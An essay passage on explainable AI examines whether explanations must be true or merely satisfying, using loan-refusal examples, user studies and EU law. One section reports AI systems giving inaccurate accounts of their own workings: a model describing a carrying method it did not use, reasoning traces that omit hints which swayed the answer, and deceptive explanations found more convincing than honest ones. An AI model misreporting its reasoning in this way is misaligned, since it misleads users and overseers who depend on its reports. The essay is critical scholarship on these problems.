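Besold had helped to test Michie's highest grade directly. In 2018, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, including Besold, published two sets of experiments on inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules from examples and background knowledge. Such a program can invent a concept to shorten its rules, for instance "parent" for "father or mother". The first set compared rules with and without invented concepts. How well people understood the rules depended on how complex the rules were and whether they contained concepts without a meaningful name.

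The second experiment used a learning program called Metagol and a relational concept, which is a concept about how things are connected. Participants could not learn the concept from examples on their own, but they could correctly apply the definition Metagol had learned. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* calls this the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. The result shows that some ideas are hard to discover but easy to use once somebody has stated them.

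Two of Besold's co-authors then found that explanations can also do harm. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, defined the effect of an explanation as a difference:

effect = average score after studying the explanation − average score after studying the examples alone

A negative effect means that people would have done better without the explanation. The experiment to measure this effect used noughts and crosses disguised as a game about capturing territory on three islands, so that players could not rely on experience. A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more and then faced another 15. During training everybody saw the right answers, and one group also received explanations in words and pictures.

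The analysis covered 58 of the 90 people recruited online, those whose first scores were middling, with 29 in each group. The explanations made no difference to wins in one move. The group given explanations did better than the other group on wins in two moves (p = 0.028), but its own performance on wins in three moves fell after the explanations (p = 0.005). Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect, which Ai and colleagues attributed to adults already knowing the game and schoolchildren being overwhelmed.

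They explain the pattern by a "cognitive window". An explanation harms people if its rule is too complex for them to take in, and it does not help if applying the rule is as much work as solving the problem unaided. The three-move rule had seven clauses, while they estimated that the online participants could manage about two. They drew that estimate from the same experiment, so it still needs testing on other people. The trial does show that a correct explanation can leave its recipient worse off than no explanation, which an evaluation based only on accuracy would miss.

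Long explanations may work better when given in stages. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, found that people understood more when they learned concepts in order of increasing complexity.

Besold also co-wrote "Trepan Reloaded" (2020), which extends Trepan, the algorithm that grows a decision tree to imitate a neural network. The new version uses domain knowledge, such as an ontology, which is a formal description of a field's concepts and how they are related. Confalonieri and colleagues report that this made the trees easier for people to understand. But an applicant who understands a tree perfectly can still get bad advice from it if the tree and the network disagree on her case.

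Language models can now write the explanations. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether such explanations help people choose better. Participants had to find a fault in an electrical circuit by picking the most informative test, ideally one that rules out half of the possible faults. The study recruited 150 people and analysed data from 144. Of these, 40 learned without explanations, 62 received explanations written by language models and 42 received short ones written by experts. Everyone trained on circuits and then solved problems about circuits, water pipes and searching an ordered list.

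The explanations had no significant effect on any of the three kinds of problem. Among the 56 participants who started well, those given the experts' explanations did better on circuits than either other group. This result came from an exploratory subgroup analysis, so it needs to be tested in a new trial. The experts kept to the central rule, while the language models wrote longer explanations.

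The same study also had language models grade explanations, and they graded the machine-written ones higher than the hand-made templates that had helped people in earlier experiments. So a high grade from a language model did not predict that people would learn anything. The machine-written explanations came from early 2025 models. Current models are much more capable and may well write better ones, but researchers would still have to test them on people.

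All of these trials taught people a skill they could practise, but a refused applicant has one decision to respond to and may get only one chance to put things right. A closer test of the first criterion would give explanations to some refused applicants and not to others, then count how many in each group later qualify.

### What to include and what to leave out

The best-known attempt to bring research on human explanation into AI is Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which Besold and Uckelman do not cite. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and drew four findings from them. People ask why one thing happened instead of another. They expect to hear one or two causes, not all of them, and biases influence which ones the explainer picks. Causes explain better than probabilities do. Explaining is also social, since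 the explainer works from what she thinks the other person already believes.

Both debt targets in the loan example fit the first two findings because they compare refusal with approval and pick out a single cause, but only one target is right. An explanation can therefore have the form people prefer and still mislead them. The social finding offers a remedy, since in a conversation the applicant could ask whether 29 per cent would be enough, and a truthful answer would expose the mistake. Besold and Uckelman's criteria apply to a system's output and do not require that anyone be able to question it.

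Confalonieri and colleagues addressed some of this in 2021 by proposing that explanations should be causal, counterfactual, social, selective, transparent, semantic and interactive. "Counterfactual" covers Miller's point about contrast, and "semantic" means that the symbols in an explanation are tied to a formal store of knowledge, such as an ontology. A transparent explanation may let the recipient see that the system is wrong, and an interactive one lets her revise her earlier beliefs. An explanation with both of these properties would give the applicant a chance of discovering a wrongly recorded move.

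The review presents the seven as recommendations, not as necessary or sufficient conditions. None corresponds to epistemic satisfaction. The review lists Besold's role as project administration and editing, and credits the concept and first draft to others, so this omission does not show that he had changed his mind.

Confalonieri and colleagues also report a finding that bears on Besold and Uckelman's tolerance of incomplete explanations. In 2013 Todd Kulesza and co-workers studied how explanations affect users' understanding of a system. Completeness appeared to matter more than soundness, and oversimplified explanations damaged users' trust. Sokol and Flach describe a complete understanding as one that holds generally and a sound one as accurate about the particular case.

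This suggests that leaving things out does more harm than Besold and Uckelman allow for, since somebody who distrusts an explanation is unlikely to feel that her search is over. It does not refute them, because they never made trust a requirement. "Get it to 27%" is sound but rather incomplete by Sokol and Flach's definitions. The lender could add that her income and her recent move also counted. She would still know what to do, and if she had not actually moved, she would also know what to dispute.

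## May an explanation be partly false, and is a satisfied user enough?

Besold and Uckelman allow an explanation to leave things out and also to contain falsehoods. Their main argument for allowing falsehood comes from physics. Over the twentieth century, physicists moved from J. J. Thomson's model of the atom to Rutherford's, then to Bohr's and on to wave mechanics, and the models' explanatory power grew. Besold and Uckelman argue that it could not have grown if the earlier models, being false, had explained nothing. They hold that Newtonian mechanics also still explains, though relativity explains more in some contexts.

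A realist can handle these cases by crediting each model for its true parts. Bohr was wrong that electrons circle the nucleus like planets, but he was right that an atom's energy can take only certain values, and the true part explains why hydrogen gives off light of particular colours.

The doctor who spares her patient worrying details is a weaker example, because she may say nothing false. Her explanation is incomplete, but most realists don't object to incomplete explanations.

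### Thunder gods

Besold and Uckelman require an explanation to be at least approximately true. They consider people who explained thunder by Zeus's thunderbolts, Thor's hammer or the drum of the Chinese god Leigong. In the right setting, they say, such a story satisfies the hearer and gives her something to do, such as offering a sacrifice. They grant that it falls far short of the truth and conclude that it is not a very good explanation, but by their own condition it should not be an explanation at all.

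Besold and Uckelman could fix this by treating truth only as something that makes explanations better. An appeal to thunder gods would then be a bad explanation, and so would a false but plausible reason that a bank gave an applicant. Or they could keep truth as a requirement, in which case neither would be an explanation at all. Their criteria for AI favour the second option, because they include sufficient truth as a necessary condition. So does their demand that an explanation let the hearer act in a more informed way, since someone who makes a sacrifice to stop the thunder is not better informed.

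Besold and Uckelman call the question of how much truth is enough important, but they do not answer it. Distance from the truth cannot settle it alone. In the loan example, the debt target of 30 per cent was close to the correct 27, but the applicant who relied on it was still refused. Students learn a good deal from Bohr's orbits, even though these look nothing like a real atom.

### Does understanding require truth?

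Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, holds that an explanation must be true. He reports that anyone who drops this condition seems forced to accept that phlogiston, a substance that does not exist, explained why things burn. But he thinks nobody can meet the condition for a deep neural network, because its decisions cannot be traced to particular causal paths through its layers. He therefore wants XAI to aim instead at understanding, which on many accounts can rest partly on falsehoods. Some philosophers require only the central claims to be true. Catherine Elgin goes further and calls science's idealised models "felicitous falsehoods" that scientists could not do without.

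Páez is too pessimistic about true explanations. One can find out whether an applicant would have got the loan with lower debt payments by running the system again with the lower figure, without knowing anything about its layers. He also points to randomness in how engineers train and evaluate networks, but a trained scoring network normally gives the same output for the same input.

Gaszczyk, in *Helping others to understand*, allows false explanations outright. On his account, a speaker explains something properly only if she puts her audience in a position to understand it. A primary-school teacher who knows that humans and great apes share an ancestor may tell his pupils that humans descended from apes. This is false, but the pupils now grasp that species evolve and that apes are close relatives, and later lessons can correct the rest. The university version would have been an improper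 explanation, because the pupils could not have followed it.

Creationism fails on this account because it gives no understanding of evolution. Gaszczyk borrows a test from de Regt and Gijsbers, who ask whether a theory yields correct predictions, practical applications and better science. Newton's theory of gravity passes this test, but explaining thunder by gods would not. The test is a better answer to the thunder gods example than Besold and Uckelman's own, because it specifies what a false theory must do to be useful.

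The idea is harder to apply to a refused applicant. The teacher knows the full theory and chooses a falsehood that leads towards it, but the applicant will get no later lesson. Páez and Gaszczyk also note that philosophers defend understanding based on falsehoods mainly for whole subjects, such as evolution. Most still require truth for understanding why something happened, which is what the applicant wants to know.

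### Idealisation or rationalisation?

The dispute matters in practice for methods such as LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a complicated system's behaviour around one decision. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) defends such methods against what he calls the rationalisation objection. The simple model computes something different from the original and sometimes gives a different output. Critics conclude that it gives people a false impression of understanding, which Babic and co-authors called "fool's gold" in 2021.

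Fleisher answers that scientific models have the same two faults. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its temperature and amount, and treats the molecules as if they did not interact. A well-known model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both give understanding because their falsehoods make the model simple enough to grasp, show what makes no important difference, or remove real influences that would hide the pattern of interest. Fleisher finds all three benefits in LIME. When it sets a feature's influence to zero, for instance, the reader learns that small changes to that feature would not have altered the decision.

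This refutes the claim that such methods can never give understanding, but the comparison makes them look better than they are. A physicist knows that molecules interact, so she recognises the gas law's assumption of zero interaction as a simplification. An applicant who sees no mention of her house move cannot tell whether it made no difference or whether the method missed it. Physicists also know when the gas law fails, while a LIME model may be minutes old and cover only one person. Fleisher concedes that LIME and its rival SHAP can identify different features as the most important for the same decision.

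He is also stricter about what a lender owes people. If the lender says it refused an applicant because of her low income, he argues, low income must really have driven the decision. Otherwise the lender has not respected her right to an explanation, even if she understands every word. The reason given must therefore be true, even if the model used to find it contains falsehoods.

That gives a workable distinction between simplification and rationalisation. A simplification changes or omits details but correctly answers what the person needs to know, whereas a rationalisation makes the decision look sensible without describing what produced it. The two can read exactly alike, so somebody has to test an explanation to find out which it is.

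Boge and Mosig demand such tests in science. When researchers use XAI to explain something in the world, such as a disease, they should derive predictions that could fail; otherwise they have only a "just so story". To compare rival explanations, Boge and Mosig adopt a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains a piece of evidence E:

explanatory power = [P(H if E) − P(H if not E)] / [P(H if E) + P(H if not E)]

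Here P is a probability, and the result runs from −1 to 1. Although they developed the demand for science, it suits a bank's letter well. Suppose the letter says that a recent move counted against the applicant (H), a sceptic thinks the system ignored it, and both are equally likely to be right. Someone deletes the move and runs the application again. If the letter is right, the score has a 95 per cent chance of changing, allowing for mistakes in the test; if the sceptic is right, the chance is 5 per cent. A changed score (E) then raises the probability of H to 0.95, while an unchanged one lowers it to 0.05, so the power is (0.95 − 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.9.

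If the evidence is the refusal itself, and the refusal was equally likely on both accounts, the power is 0. The letter fits the refusal, but so does the sceptic's view, so the fit gives no reason to believe the letter.

### The satisfied and the unsatisfied user

Besold and Uckelman make the user's satisfaction a necessary condition, so nothing counts as an explanation to an applicant who is never satisfied. She may reject a true, clear and complete account of her score because she is convinced that the bank dislikes people from her district. It would be odd to say that the bank has therefore explained nothing. Besold and Uckelman could ask instead whether a reasonable person with her knowledge and purpose would be satisfied, but that is hard to reconcile with their view that nobody can determine what explains something to someone else.

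There is more evidence of the opposite problem, that people are satisfied too easily. In the 1970s the psychologist Ellen Langer and two co-workers introduced the idea of "placebic" information, which has the form of a reason but no content. People accepted such reasons when the favour asked of them was small.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested empty explanations from an AI agent. They asked 189 people to choose the ages at which imaginary Americans should start claiming their state pension. Everyone saw the best answer after each of ten practice cases, and a third of the participants got nothing more. Another third also got an empty explanation, such as that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The rest got a useful one, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to increase the monthly payments. All participants then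 decided ten new cases without help.

The people given useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for those given empty ones (p = 0.0025) and 2.87 for those given none. Yet the two groups given explanations were equally satisfied with the agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Two of the three statements behind that score were about enjoying the agent, so it measures epistemic satisfaction only roughly. The two groups' ratings of whether the explanations had helped them understand, which are closer to what Besold and Uckelman mean, were neither clearly different nor shown to be equivalent. People given empty explanations were also no more satisfied with the practice session than those given none.

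Shymanski and colleagues also describe earlier work in which people overrated their own understanding. Chromik and co-workers gave users explanations of single decisions, which were not enough for them to understand the system. The users, especially those without expertise, thought they understood it, but rated their understanding lower after a test. In another study, by Eiband and co-workers, empty explanations raised trust as much as real ones did in a system that recommended healthy choices.

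False explanations can be worse than empty ones. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports its main result in its title, and adds that such systems can strengthen belief in misinformation. But in the experiment behind *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised participants' reported trust, and lowered it for the most accurate classifier. Participants did not trust a very bad classifier, whatever explanation came with it.

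None of this refutes the four criteria taken together, since an empty or false explanation fails at least one criterion other than satisfaction. But it is a reason for designers not to measure satisfaction alone. Dissatisfaction may be the more useful signal, because it can reveal that the system answered a question the person had not asked.

### When a language model explains itself

The difference between a satisfying explanation and a true one matters a great deal for language models, because they write fluent explanations of their own answers. In a 2025 study of one of Anthropic's models, Lindsey and colleagues traced how it added 36 and 59. One path through the network approximated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry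 the 1, and then add the tens. It had presumably learned to explain sums from text that people wrote, and to compute them in whatever way worked during training.

The school method of carrying the one correctly explains why 36 and 59 make 95, which is all a child learning to add needs, but it is a false account of how the model reached the answer. Besold and Uckelman's attention to the asker's purpose helps distinguish the child from an engineer who wants to know whether the model will get other sums right. A refused applicant, like the engineer, needs to know how the system reached its answer, so a good reason for refusing people like her is of no use if the system acted on something else.

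Many newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but these "reasoning traces" can omit something that influenced the answer. Yanda Chen and co-workers at Anthropic tested for this in 2025 by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied how such texts affect readers. They recruited high-school graduates, 25 for each of five conditions, and showed each participant eight hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance examination with answers from DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for correctly judging which answers were right.

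| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall | Found it helpful for seeing how the AI got there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Case for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

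The last column shows how helpful participants found each text for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the case for the answer most helpful, although a different model had written it afterwards and had no part in producing the answer. They rated the trace, the only text from the actual run, least helpful. Palod and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings has made models good at writing satisfying explanations.

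They also conclude that traces and one-sided explanations increase false trust, but their numbers do not support this well. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and it was highest, at 47.3 per cent, when participants saw no explanation. The trace led people to accept more right answers and made almost no difference to how many wrong ones they accepted. The one-sided explanation did raise acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so this could easily be chance. Participants accepted the fewest wrong answers when the text argued both sides. That result needs a larger trial, but it suggests that giving people reasons to doubt an answer along with reasons to accept it would be an easy remedy.

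### What European law asks for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what this means. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria assessed her credit automatically. According to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good.

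The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the explanation must let her understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it applied, so she can tell which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but it may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, as the 27 per cent answer in the loan example does for debt payments.

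The ruling in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) gives most support to communicative effectiveness. It also goes further than Besold and Uckelman, who do not require that a person be able to contest a decision. The ruling supports accuracy and truth too, because nobody can properly challenge a decision using a false account of it, and the judgment lists checking the accuracy of the information among its subjects. According to MLex's summary, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a company that claims a trade secret must inform an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. An outsider may then see information that the customer cannot. The ruling does not require that the customer be satisfied, so she cannot veto an explanation.

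Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right for people seriously affected by a decision made using a high-risk system. They can ask whoever used the system, such as a lender, for clear and meaningful explanations of its role and of the main elements of the decision. As Agent Liability EU's guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out, this covers decisions in which a human took part, while the GDPR's Article 22 covers only solely automated ones. "Clear and meaningful" again supports communicative effectiveness, and "main elements" allows the selective but accurate account that Besold and Uckelman's second criterion permits. Nothing in the article permits a false account, and it does not mention user satisfaction.

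It is less clear whether an applicant can already use this right. Under *Article 113*, as amended in July 2026, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not in the chapter that lawmakers postponed. But that chapter does contain the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk, which apply only from 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain.

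### Auditing outcomes instead

If explanations are so easy to fake and so hard to check, regulators might do better to audit outcomes. They could examine thousands of a lender's decisions and check how often approved applicants repaid, whether the lender refused some groups more often than others with similar finances, and how many refusals it reversed on appeal. Such an audit works even on systems that nobody can interpret, and it does not depend on what applicants understand or how they feel. It can also reveal discrimination that no single letter to an applicant would show.

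Boge and Mosig's history of scurvy shows what can go wrong when people know that something works but not why. James Lind's trial in the eighteenth century showed that lemons cured the disease, and the British navy began issuing them to all sailors in 1797. The remedy then failed unpredictably for more than a century, because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. They did not know what these failures had in common until scientists identified vitamin C. A lender with excellent results may likewise get worse ones when the economy changes, and it may not anticipate this if it does not know what its system relies on.

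Audits also do little for individual applicants. If a lender's records are wrong about one applicant in a thousand, the errors will hardly affect its overall results, but each of those applicants needs to learn which entry to dispute.

Regulators can audit the explanations too. They could take a sample of refusal letters, change each applicant's data as the letter advises, rerun the system and count how many applicants would now get the loan. The letter that told the applicant to get her debt payments below 30 per cent would fail this test, even if she was satisfied with it.
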